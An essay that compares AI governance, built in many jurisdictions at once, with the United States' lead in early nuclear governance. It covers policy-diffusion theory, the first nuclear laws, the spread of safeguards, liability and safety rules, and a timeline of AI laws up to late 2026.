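# Building AI Governance in Many Countries at Once, Compared with the American Lead in Nuclear Governance

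## Two orders of building and the question they raise

AI governance is the set of laws, public bodies, technical standards and international agreements that shape how companies and governments develop and use artificial intelligence. Nuclear governance is the equivalent for reactors, nuclear material and weapons, and is several decades older. People who write about AI policy often compare the two, sometimes by the order in which countries acted. The United States passed a nuclear law in 1946 and other countries came later, whereas AI laws and public bodies appeared in many places within a few years of each other.

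Backovsky and Bryson describe the American lead in nuclear governance in a 2023 essay for CIRSD, a foreign-policy think tank. They write that the United States soon lost its nuclear monopoly but remained "the principal nuclear player", and that its policies produced decades of widely effective global governance. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes AI regulation in eight jurisdictions as of August 2026. (A jurisdiction is a territory that can make and enforce its own rules, such as a country, the European Union or a US state.) The EU has a law that sorts AI uses by risk, and South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute. The United Kingdom relies on each sector's existing regulators, while Japan and Singapore make heavy use of coordination and guidance to industry.

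In sequential building, one jurisdiction makes rules first and others follow after seeing or receiving them. In parallel building, several jurisdictions make rules in the same few years, before any of those rules has produced results. Real histories can mix the two. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, recalls that national, regional and international actors competed to set the early nuclear rules too.

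### First with what?

A country can be first with a technology, first with a statute, or first with a working regulator, meaning a body that has staff, collects information and can make companies change what they do. In the usual account of nuclear history, the United States was first in all three. In AI, no one country has been. An American company, OpenAI, set off the current wave of public attention when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but China was the first country to regulate generative AI, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) describes binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, and a registry in which developers had to file information about their algorithms, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The Act entered into force in August 2024. *How to Regulate,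 or Not Regulate, AI* (Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, 2026), published in The Regulatory Review, recounts that the European Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it planned to revise the Act, before all of it applied.

"Sooner" is also ambiguous, because it depends on the starting point. The American nuclear law came about a year after the first bomb test in 1945, and China's rules on generative AI came less than a year after ChatGPT, so by that measure the two technologies are close. But the American law came eight years after the discovery of fission in 1938, while AI law came decades after the first AI programs of the 1950s. The comparison also depends on what the rules cover. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) distinguishes the domestic use of AI systems, where regulation is under way and broadly feasible, from the development of ever more capable systems, where structural constraints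 weaken the traditional approaches. A government could regulate hiring software early and still have no rules that bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

### The hopeful argument and the gloomy one

The hopeful argument runs as follows:

1. Many governments acted on AI early and within a few years of each other.
2. Governments learn from one another's successes and failures.
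3. Good rules spread from the places that tried them to the places that did not.
4. So AI should come under effective rules sooner than nuclear technology did.

The gloomy argument begins from the same observation:

1. Many governments acted on AI early, and they acted separately.
2. Rules made separately overlap, conflict or leave gaps.
3. Governments that want AI companies and investment bid their rules down to get them.
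4. So parallel building should leave AI with weaker governance than a common set of rules would.

Both are reconstructions. The writers below defend parts of them, mostly without the nuclear comparison in the conclusion.

On the hopeful side, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan treat the EU and China as two experiments from which other countries can learn. Gasser (2024), in *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation*, calls experimentation the right strategy, provided regulators can learn from one another. Gasser and Mayer-Schonberger argue in *On the Shoulders of Others* that harmonising rules makes sense once regulators know what they want and how to get it. Harmonising earlier risks locking in rules that are inefficient or serve the wrong goal. Howell (2024), in *Competition in AI Regulation*, goes further and considers competition between rulebooks essential for an emerging industry.

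Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives the most developed theory. The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules abroad, because companies apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. Crum contrasts this with "experimentalist governance", an idea from the political theorists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, in which no central body sets the rules and nobody knows which instruments work best. Regulators watch one another's efforts and copy selectively, depending on how similar they think their circumstances are. They may converge on what works, or continue to differ where their circumstances do. Crum's assessment is a forecast based on the nature of AI and the text of the EU AI Act, made before the Act had much of a record abroad.

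At least as many writers are pessimistic. Csernatoni (2024), at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sees competing initiatives instead of a coherent approach. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that international frameworks, national rules and industry standards are growing apart, and that without coordination the world risks a regulatory race to the bottom. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, analyse regulation as a game. A government regulates; companies comply, leave, or move the regulated activity somewhere laxer; the government then tolerates the evasion or extends its law beyond its borders. When many governments regulate at once, companies can reward the lax ones with jobs and exports. If many governments extend their laws abroad instead, companies face conflicting duties and lose the savings of selling one product everywhere. Lancieri and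 colleagues expect a mixture of fragmentation and occasional bursts of cooperation for AI.

Their model does allow a better result, in which several local regimes coexist at low cost because companies can adapt products cheaply and governments tolerate some evasion. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) suggest in *Pragmatic pluralism* that something like this is already visible. They analysed 327 documents from four international forums, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and found that all four address the same ten themes but with different tools. To reduce bias in algorithms, for instance, one forum favours supervised trials of new products and another favours representative datasets. The three researchers conclude that different rules can do the same job. But official documents mainly show what the forums intend, so they are poor evidence that the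 different tools reduce bias equally well.

The two camps agree on the opening fact but disagree about what governments do with each other's rules. The hopeful argument has a difficulty, because governments that legislate before any of them has results cannot learn from each other's results when drafting. They have to learn later, by revising their rules. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want exactly that, but they concede in The Regulatory Review that institutions tend to prefer stability and that rules often persist after the evidence has turned against them. The hopeful argument also depends on the assumption that nuclear governance was slow because one country led it.

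### Four ways a policy travels

Political scientists call the process by which one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice *policy diffusion*. They usually name four channels:

- Learning: a city restricts smoking in restaurants because other cities did so and their restaurants kept their customers.
- Competition: Luxembourg and the Netherlands match the incentives that Ireland offers technology companies.
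- Imitation: a small city copies a bigger neighbour because it wants to look like it, whatever the policy's results.
- Coercion: American states raise their drinking age because they would otherwise lose federal highway money.

The list varies a little between sources. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, report that these four have become widely accepted, but criticise the scheme as patchy. Gilardi (2016) finds consensus on only three, leaving out coercion, and Heinze, in *Mechanism-Based Thinking on Policy Diffusion*, adds socialization. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) includes a strand in which experts and international organisations define what counts as proper policy, which is close to imitation.

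The smoking examples come from Shipan and Volden (2008). *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* examines three kinds of antismoking policy in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. It considers two possibilities that closely match the two arguments about AI. Local governments may serve as laboratories that learn from one another, or they may harm one another through competition and coercion. Because learning, competition and imitation can all lead a city to adopt what its neighbours have adopted, the paper tests for each mechanism separately. Learning should make adoption more likely as a policy spreads through the state, and imitation should make it more likely when the nearest bigger city adopts the policy. The effect of competition should depend on economic spillovers to and from nearby cities, and the effect of coercion on whether the state has passed a law that covers or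 overrides the city's.

Shipan and Volden found evidence for all four. Imitation faded faster than the rest, and larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate or to worry about losing business. Shipan and Volden measured learning indirectly, by counting opportunities to learn. They justified this by arguing that antismoking laws eventually proved successful and few cities repealed them, a condition that AI laws do not yet meet.

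AI governance has plausible examples of several channels. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* reports that different governments have set up similar AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Governments may have imitated one another, or several may have learned that the design was useful. American pressure on the EU to loosen the AI Act, which Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser describe, is closer to coercion, and so is President Trump's executive order seeking to override state AI laws.

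### What the nuclear comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The order in which national governments legislated is not one of these areas.

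Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful in three ways, even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help analysts describe how rivalry in AI resembles or departs from the Cold War. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed to cement American dominance, and an AI plan that locks in one country's lead may meet the same response. Finally, the comparison widens the range of proposals that people will discuss, since statesmen once seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. The review therefore shows how people who found the analogy worth pursuing have used it, but provides little evidence of whether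 their advice was good.

Critics mostly object to a narrower idea, an IAEA for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable danger after Hiroshima, while they saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They add that bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can detect, but software has no such bottleneck. They prefer the US Food and Drug Administration as a model for releasing products and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model for gathering evidence.

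Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), name three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology. It is hard to keep anyone from getting it, because even tight controls on advanced chips have not stopped smuggling, and better algorithms can partly make up for fewer chips. And its strategic value grows gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position. *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that building nuclear-style institutions fast enough to keep up with AI is probably unrealistic.

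These are strong objections to copying nuclear inspection wholesale. Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Some of the works in Hatz's review likewise propose monitoring chips but not software. These arguments don't settle whether it helps to have one government go first. That question is about how governments affect each other and could be asked of any technology.

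### Two histories and too many differences

The critics' list also matters to that question because each difference on it is a rival explanation. If AI comes under effective rules sooner than nuclear technology did, the reason might be parallel building, but it might also be the absence of wartime secrecy, the prominence of private companies, or the fact that AI legislators could borrow from product-safety law, as the EU did. The technology itself may have determined the order of building. In 1946 one government had the bomb, whereas AI development spans tens of firms and countries (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), which gave many governments a reason to act at the same time. That spread also makes AI harder to control. If so, anyone who simply compared the two cases would blame parallel building for a difficulty that the technology caused.

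The American lead in nuclear governance cannot be compared with a case in which several powers built nuclear rules together, because no such case exists. Hatz reports that scholars in the field also complain of having a single case and no counterfactual. The outcome of AI governance is not yet known, since governments are revising laws whose effects nobody has had time to measure.

More AI jurisdictions would help less than one might hope. Shipan and Volden had 675 cities, while the broader inventory in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* covers thirteen jurisdictions. Resemblance between jurisdictions also proves little about diffusion. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), which compares public lists of the AI systems that government bodies use, treats clustering in time and place as consistent with diffusion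 but not proof of it, because officials facing similar problems with a limited vocabulary may write similar documents independently.

The mechanisms should be examined separately because they leave different evidence and have different consequences. If governments are learning, they should cite results from elsewhere and change their rules in response. If they are competing, they should make concessions after a company threatens to leave or a rival makes an offer. If they are imitating, they should borrow names and wording before any results are available. The signs of coercion are threats, funding conditions or a higher law. Shipan and Volden expect good outcomes from learning and are wary of the other mechanisms, so a rule's rapid spread may be good or bad news depending on which mechanism caused it. Rules can provide backup without diffusion, because if one government abandons its rules,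 a neighbour's can stay in force even if neither government ever paid attention to the other.

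## How nuclear rules began and how American ones spread

France and New Zealand had begun to govern nuclear energy before President Truman signed the American Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, which is where the usual account starts. France had a state atomic energy commission, and New Zealand had a law restricting uranium and reactors. Australia, Canada and Britain passed laws of their own before the end of the year. The United States had built the first atomic bomb, but its rules did not spread far until after 1953, when it began to export nuclear technology.

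### Six laws in thirteen months

| Date | Country | Law | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 1945 (published 31 October) | France | Ordinance 45-2563 | Nuclear research, reactor building, and uranium prospecting and mining, through a new state commission |
| 7 December 1945 | New Zealand | Atomic Energy Act | Uranium in the ground, its mining and sale; possession of fissionable material; reactors |
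| 1 August 1946 | United States | Atomic Energy Act | All fissionable material and nearly all plants making it, through state ownership; trade in uranium and thorium; information |
| 14 August 1946 | Australia | Atomic Energy (Control of Materials) Act | Materials that could be used to produce atomic energy |
| 31 August 1946 | Canada | Atomic Energy Control Act | Development and use of atomic energy, through a licensing board; secret information |
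| 6 November 1946 | United Kingdom | Atomic Energy Act | Minerals, materials, plant, contracts, secret information and patents, through a minister |

The French ordinance that created the country's atomic energy commission, the CEA, is dated either 18 or 30 October 1945, depending on the source, but even its publication came nine months before the American Act. The *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique* (1945) carries the later date, and the official gazette printed it the next day. According to the CEA's *Pionniers d’hier, précurseurs de demain*, a legal adviser's draft reached General de Gaulle on 14 October and the government approved it on the 18th. The Evening Star's *France to Investigate Atomic Energy* (1945), which ran a cable from Paris dated 18 October, reported the same cabinet decision. The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Décret n° 2016-311* (2016)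 cites ordinance 45-2563 as the ordinance of 18 October, published on the 31st, and Grammatico-Vidal's *Changes in the Legal Status of the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA)* (2009) also uses the earlier date.

The CEA was more a builder than a regulator. The ordinance gave it 500 million francs to do research for science, industry and national defence, to build reactors on an industrial scale, and to study how to protect against the destructive effects of atomic energy. It also gave the CEA control of uranium prospecting and mining, in agreement with the ministries concerned. The head of the government chaired its governing committee. In *Political Designs*, Hecht (2019) traces the idea for the CEA to private negotiations after Hiroshima, in which the politician Raoul Dautry and the physicist Frédéric Joliot persuaded de Gaulle that a nuclear programme would raise France's standing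 and speed its recovery.

If we count only laws that restrict private people, the history should therefore start with New Zealand. Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Atomic Energy Act 1945*, nobody could possess plutonium or enriched uranium, or build, import or run a reactor, without a minister's written consent. People who found uranium had three months to report it. Parliament left room for science by letting universities run a reactor of up to 1,000 watts. The debate explains why a country with no nuclear industry wanted such a law. In the Press Association's *Atomic Energy Bill*, a newspaper report from December 1945, the acting minister of mines described uranium finds along the west coast of the South Island, and the prime minister added that foreign prospectors had been finding uranium without telling anyone. One opposition member supported the bill but thought its penalties, up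 to £1,000 or five years in prison, "tremendously fierce and savage".

The American law, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), went furthest. It created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that owned all fissionable material in the country (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies needed a licence to trade in mined uranium or thorium, and exports of fissionable material were illegal. Congress would not share industrial information with other countries until someone had devised enforceable safeguards against military use. This condition shut out even wartime allies. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes an early version of the bill that reflected the Manhattan Project scientists' wish for research and openness, and late changes that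 added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets.

Canada's Act set up the Atomic Energy Control Board, a five-member body that worked through a comprehensive licensing system (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Atomic Energy Control Board*). In November, the UK Parliament (1946) passed an Act that gave similar powers to a minister, who could demand information, send in inspectors and take over mineral rights, materials and plant in return for compensation. The Act also made it a crime to disclose the design of a nuclear plant without the minister's consent, although the minister could not refuse consent for information of no importance to defence. The Australian Parliament's *Atomic Energy (Control of Materials) Act 1946* (1946) controlled materials expressly in the interests of defence.

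The governments that passed these laws mainly wanted to control uranium and whatever could be made from it. The American, Canadian and British laws also protected secrets, as one would expect from the partners in the wartime bomb project. None of the laws dealt with the safety of nuclear power stations, which did not exist yet.

There is little sign that the other countries were following an American statute. The French drafters modelled their law on the nationalised Renault car works, and said they had kept as close to a known pattern as such an unusual subject allowed. New Zealand's acting minister of mines mentioned Canada, where the state had taken over a private company's uranium deposits. Canadian officials began work on their law on 20 September 1945, more than ten months before Truman signed the American one. Australia's law came thirteen days after the American Act, too soon to have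 been drafted in response. But Britain's came three months after it, and British ministers could certainly have studied what Congress had done.

The laws were not fully independent either. Hiroshima prompted all of them, and the wartime partners had shared some of the work they now wanted to protect. The Commonwealth countries also had a common legal tradition. In 1957, for instance, New Zealand amended its Act to cover "prescribed substances", the term Britain had used in 1946. But rather than spreading from one country to the rest, state control of nuclear materials and secrets arose nearly in parallel, within thirteen months and before any country had results from which another could learn.

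Canada may have had a working regulator before the United States did. It appointed its board in September 1946 and brought its Act into force on 12 October. The AEC took over from the American army on 1 January 1947. It was far larger than the Canadian board, and was responsible for building bombs as well as enforcing rules.

### The talks at the United Nations

Meanwhile, governments were discussing whether nuclear technology should be under national control at all. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Regulation* recounts that the Council of Foreign Ministers asked the United Nations in December 1945 to set up a commission on international control, which the UN did the next month. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France, China and Canada had permanent places on it, and six other countries took turns. The members examined several proposals for an international authority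 to develop atomic energy, including the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. They never agreed on one. The Canadian regulator puts this down to differing national interests and adds that many countries had "concurrently begun developing legislation" of their own, with more success.

Governments turned to national laws before diplomacy had failed. France and New Zealand acted before the UN commission existed, and the other four countries passed their laws during its first year, while the talks were still going on.

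Some of the laws anticipated an international agreement. One stated purpose of Canada's Act was to let the country take part in international control, and the French ordinance assigned the CEA to advise the government in negotiations. General Andrew McNaughton, Canada's senior representative on the UN commission, became the first president of Canada's national board. The new laws may have made agreement harder, since each government now had legal control over something an international authority would have wanted. But the Canadian account attributes the failure to agree to politics rather than the laws, and politics seems a sufficient explanation.

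The Canadian regulator judged national efforts "more successful". National laws did give each government control of nuclear activity on its own territory, but they could not stop another government from building a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

### What the United States exported after 1953

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the United States would share its expertise in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, under a programme that became known as Atoms for Peace. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The NRC’s International Assistance Program From the Atomic Energy Commission to Today* attributes the move away from secrecy to Soviet advances in nuclear weapons and to growing commercial competition from Canada and Britain. Secrecy had not prevented either. Eisenhower bet that the United States would gain more by becoming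 other countries' nuclear partner than by keeping its knowledge to itself.

Congress gave the policy a legal basis in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It told the AEC to promote peaceful uses at home and abroad while guarding against the diversion of material to weapons. The accounting and inspections that check for such diversion are called *safeguards*, and a country had to accept them to receive American help. The exchange worked roughly as follows:

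1. A government signed an "agreement for cooperation" with the AEC.
2. The United States supplied a research reactor, fuel or other material, often with a grant or subsidy.
3. The government accepted American controls and inspections on what it had received.
4. If the government broke the agreement, the United States had the right to recover the fuel.

The United States recruited countries quickly. By 1957 American technical missions had visited 58 countries to discuss their nuclear programmes, and 33 countries had signed agreements. By 1962, when the most generous period of funding ended, the United States had given grants for 26 research reactors and equipment grants to 19 other countries. AEC laboratories had also set up partnerships with laboratories in Turkey, Thailand, South Korea and Colombia.

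The United States provided training as well as hardware. Argonne National Laboratory's *International School focused on peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996) describes a school near Chicago that opened in March 1955 with 40 students from 20 countries. By 1959 it had trained 420 people from 41 countries, including the United States. The courses covered reactor design, the chemistry and metallurgy of reactor materials, and the handling of irradiated material. Argonne's list of courses does not include licensing or inspection, so the school probably spread American engineering practice more directly than American regulation.

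The AEC was more careful with power reactors. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, resisted pressure from Congress and from within the administration to develop a small one for export. He feared the damage to American prestige if badly trained operators abroad had an accident that killed thousands. Commercial sales came later. Most of the American designs were light-water reactors, which run on low-enriched uranium, and the United States sold the fuel at subsidised prices. These reactors came to outsell foreign competitors two to one, which may have committed the industry to one design early. American officials also welcomed the sales because customers that depended on American fuel stayed within the safeguards system.

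By late 1960, 62 facilities in 23 countries were under American safeguards, according to a progress report by the AEC and the State Department, circulated under the title *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. These facilities held more than 20,000 kilograms of uranium fuel and 365 tons of heavy water, which some reactors use in place of ordinary water. The two agencies reported that inspections were continuing "without incident". They were reporting on their own programme, and their figures are a better measure of how far American inspections reached than of how much diversion they prevented. India later obtained the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States.

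### Handing safeguards to an international agency

The United States did not want to inspect other countries' reactors by itself forever. Eisenhower had proposed an international body in his 1953 speech, and governments agreed on the IAEA's statute in 1956. Much like the AEC, the IAEA was meant to promote nuclear energy, encourage safety and check for diversion, but it lacked a national regulator's power to enforce rules.

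American officials pushed their partners towards the IAEA in several ways. From August 1959 the United States could supply reactors and fuel through the agency to countries with which it had no agreement of its own. Finland and Yugoslavia were to get research reactors this way. The United States also let its agreements with Chile, Colombia, Lebanon and Pakistan lapse, and renewed six others, including those with Argentina, Brazil and Israel, for only two years, so that these governments would turn to the agency next time. It paid about a third of the agency's regular budget in 1960 and at least half of its voluntary budget.

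The agency's board provisionally approved a modest safeguards system in April 1960. It covered reactors of up to 100 megawatts of thermal power, but not large power reactors or the chemical plants that can separate plutonium from used fuel. India and the Soviet bloc still opposed it strongly. At the agency's conference that September, a large majority rejected a resolution initiated by India, which American officials thought would have severely weakened the system. The conference then voted by more than two to one for a resolution initiated by the United States. At American request, eight countries said on the record that they favoured talks on moving their safeguards to the agency. The United States offered four of its own reactors for inspection, partly to show that inspectors were no threat to sovereignty.

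Safeguards took another ten years to become a general obligation. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1965 that the IAEA should verify a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970. By this measure, American safeguards went from a national statute to a provisional international system in about six years, and to a treaty in about sixteen.

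Even in the most American part of nuclear governance, other programmes soon operated alongside the agency. Euratom, the nuclear community that six western European countries founded in 1957, had begun its own inspections by late 1960, using teams of three inspectors of different nationalities. The Soviet Union ran a smaller aid programme, mostly for its allies, which American officials saw as an imitation of their own.

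### Liability law: the idea travelled, with changes

Accident liability rules spread faster than any other American safety-related rules, but with fewer signs of outright copying. Every country faced the same problem. In the liability chapter of Nick and Burns's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022), Julia Schwartz explains that a serious reactor accident could do enormous damage, some of which might not show for years. Under ordinary law, victims would have to identify which of many firms was at fault and prove it. The firms faced unlimited claims and could not get adequate insurance, so builders and suppliers were reluctant to take part in the industry.

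Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined private insurance with government cover. Britain and West Germany passed laws dealing with nuclear liability in 1959. The western European countries then agreed on the Paris Convention in July 1960, and the Vienna Convention, intended for the whole world, followed in 1963. The special regime that emerged has five principles:

- The operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if nobody proves that it was at fault.
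- Only the operator is liable, so victims need not sue the builder or the suppliers.
- The operator must have insurance or some other financial security.
- Its liability has an upper limit, at least in many countries.
- Victims must bring their claims within a set time.

The American and European versions differ on whom victims can hold liable. The conventions use "legal channelling", under which only the operator is liable. The United States uses "economic channelling", under which a court can hold a supplier liable but the operator's cover pays. Victims receive the same compensation either way, and suppliers get much the same protection.

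The sums differed far more. Price-Anderson originally offered 500 million dollars of government cover on top of about 60 million of private insurance. The 1960 progress report describes a European convention with a normal maximum of 15 million dollars for each accident and a minimum of 5 million. Euratom's staff were already drafting a supplement that could bring the total to around 120 million. If the Europeans were copying Price-Anderson, they copied its structure but not its amounts.

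It is hard to say how much other governments copied the American Act. They had no results to learn from, because there had been no large nuclear claims under it. The common problem Schwartz describes in Nick and Burns's book would have pushed them towards similar answers anyway. But there was also a commercial reason to follow the American example. A supplier that feared ruin after an accident in its customer's country would want protection in that country's law, and many of the leading suppliers were American. On that reading, the pressure came from companies as much as from governments.

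The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The first European national laws followed in 1959, the Paris Convention in 1960 and the Vienna Convention in 1963. Ratification took longer, so the Paris Convention did not come into force until 1968 and the Vienna Convention until 1977.

### Reactor safety: borrowed standards and a forty-year wait

A country that bought a reactor in the 1960s or 1970s had no international safety standards to judge it by, so it relied on the national standards of the country that sold it. Buyers of American reactors used the rules of the AEC and, after January 1975, those of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded it as regulator. American safety rules therefore spread widely through reactor sales, without any treaty.

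Countries that adopted American rules did not automatically gain the ability to apply them. The NRC had only about two full-time staff helping foreign regulators in its early years, and about ten by 1980. It gave priority to customers for American technology, such as South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Mexico, and often let foreign officials train on the job in its offices if someone else covered the expense. Its commissioners also worried about appearing to endorse plants they had barely examined. One commissioner, Richard Kennedy, feared that a country with little or no capacity to assess a reactor would treat any favorable comment from "the great United States guys" as proof that all was well.

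American officials could insist on more by refusing an export licence. In the late 1970s members of Congress wanted the NRC to certify exported reactors, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft, and environmental groups sued to make it review foreign plants as it would domestic ones. The NRC declined to do either. The main test case was a Westinghouse reactor for the Philippines, twelve miles from an American naval base. The commissioners granted the licence after considering effects on American territory and the global commons, and left effects on the Philippines to the Philippine government. They reasoned that safety decisions belonged to sovereign states, and offered training and advice instead.

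From 1974 the AEC, and later the NRC, tried to develop common reactor safety guidelines through the IAEA. Over some twenty years the negotiators produced dozens of them, all optional. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the result a patchwork that made it difficult for Western regulators to jointly define "safe enough".

Countries that bought Soviet reactors had depended even more on their supplier. Regulators in central and eastern Europe took direction from Moscow, and when the Soviet Union withdrew in 1989, their countries had reactors but no reactor safety laws. Western governments then sent experts, and American officials helped Russia rebuild its regulator on the NRC's principles of independence, expertise and enforcement power. This was probably the most direct export of the American regulatory model, and it came almost forty years after the 1954 Act.

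Binding international rules came just as late. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments quickly agreed to notify one another of accidents and to help in emergencies. But a convention on reactor safety stalled because governments feared it would override their sovereignty. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, reassured them that national governments "alone can legislate". Agreement came only after the Cold War, with the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. That was forty years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and twenty years after the search for guidelines began.

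Carlton Stoiber, who helped draft this convention, concedes in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 100* (2018) that even it may lack a strong enforcement mechanism. Under it, governments report on their safety arrangements and review one another's reports at regular meetings. In the convention's favour, Stoiber points to its 84 parties by 2018, which included virtually every country with a nuclear power plant and many without one.

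### Supply mattered more than being first

The United States had considerable influence over other countries' nuclear rules from the mid-1950s. Its early legislation does little to explain this. Between 1946 and 1953 it had the world's most sweeping nuclear statute and a powerful commission to enforce it, but its safeguards had hardly any effect abroad because it exported neither fuel nor reactors. Its influence grew after it began to supply them. New Zealand legislated eight months before the United States but gained no comparable influence, as it had nothing that other governments badly needed.

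France developed its own nuclear capacity when the United States would not sell it enriched uranium. In 1951 the CEA's committee had to choose a type of reactor for its first large programme. American designs needed enriched uranium, which Hecht notes "was not for sale anywhere", and building an enrichment plant would take years. France had plenty of natural uranium, so the committee chose reactors that ran on it, knowing that these could also produce plutonium for weapons. It set a target of 15 kilograms of plutonium within five years. Because France relied on its own uranium and reactors, Washington had no fuel supply to which it could attach conditions, and France tested a bomb in 1960.

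A rival supplier could also weaken American control. The 1960 progress report mentions rumours that the Soviet Union would offer India a large power reactor on easy credit with "no strings attached", meaning without safeguards. American officials responded by seeking a common position among the other supplier countries. They evidently thought conditions on a sale would hold only if the buyer couldn't get the same thing elsewhere without them.

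Supplying reactors was still not enough to spread American rules. The United States sold the same reactors under two sets of rules, one for safeguards and one for safety, and these spread at very different speeds. It made safeguards a condition of supply, and within six years of the 1954 Act the IAEA had a provisional system. It set no such condition on foreign buyers' safety regulation, and a binding safety convention took forty years. The two cases differ in other ways. Safeguards served an American security interest that reactor safety abroad did not, at least until Chernobyl, and it may be easier to agree on how to count uranium than on how safe a reactor should be. But the NRC could have used export licences to press for safety and declined to, which must account for some of the difference.

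Being first helped the United States in one respect. Other countries wanted its enrichment plants and expertise, and the wartime bomb project had given it the plants and much of the expertise. This advantage lasted only as long as its technological lead. By the early 1970s, former recipients of American assistance had become competitors. The United States had published nearly all its government information on peaceful uses, and its officials were surprised when allies refused to share theirs or asked to be paid for it. The officials described their own assistance programmes as "essentially moribund".

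American leadership therefore probably did not slow nuclear governance, although the hopeful argument about AI assumes it did. The first national controls appeared within fifteen months of Hiroshima, with no country leading. Safeguards became international fairly quickly while the United States pushed hard for them. The longest delay was in reactor safety, where governments guarded their sovereignty and the leading supplier chose not to insist.

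## How AI institutions appeared in several places at once

The main AI laws arrived over a longer period than the first nuclear laws. Six countries legislated on nuclear energy within thirteen months. China issued its first rules on AI algorithms in December 2021, New York's governor signed a law on frontier developers in December 2025, and parts of the EU's AI Act will not apply until August 2028. Governments set up AI testing bodies much closer together in time. Britain and the United States announced theirs within a week of each other in late 2023.

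A single timeline would hide the differences between binding laws, voluntary commitments and testing bodies. A regulator or court can enforce a binding law, but breaking a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty. Testing bodies, such as the AI safety institutes, usually depend on companies for access to the systems they test.

### Binding rules to December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Passed or issued | Position in early December 2026 |
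|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | In force since 1 March 2022 |
| China | Rules on synthetic content | November 2022 | In force since 10 January 2023 |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI | July 2023 | In force since 15 August 2023 |
| United States | Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| Colorado | Act on high-risk AI | May 2024 | Repealed and replaced by a narrower law |
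| European Union | AI Act | June 2024 | Partly applies; high-risk rules due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | In force since 22 January 2026, with fines suspended at first |
| Japan | AI promotion act | 28 May 2025 | In force, without penalties |
| California | SB 53, on frontier developers | 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act, on frontier developers | December 2025 | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
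| United Kingdom | None | | No government bill |

### The European Union: one law, many dates

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's official timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, made several changes to the proposal, including a new chapter on general-purpose models such as the large language models behind chatbots. The final text appeared in July 2024.

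The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. They include bans on social scoring, manipulative AI, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Duties on providers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. A few weeks earlier, the Commission had published a voluntary code of practice that shows these providers how to comply. Nearly 1,000 participants helped develop it, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

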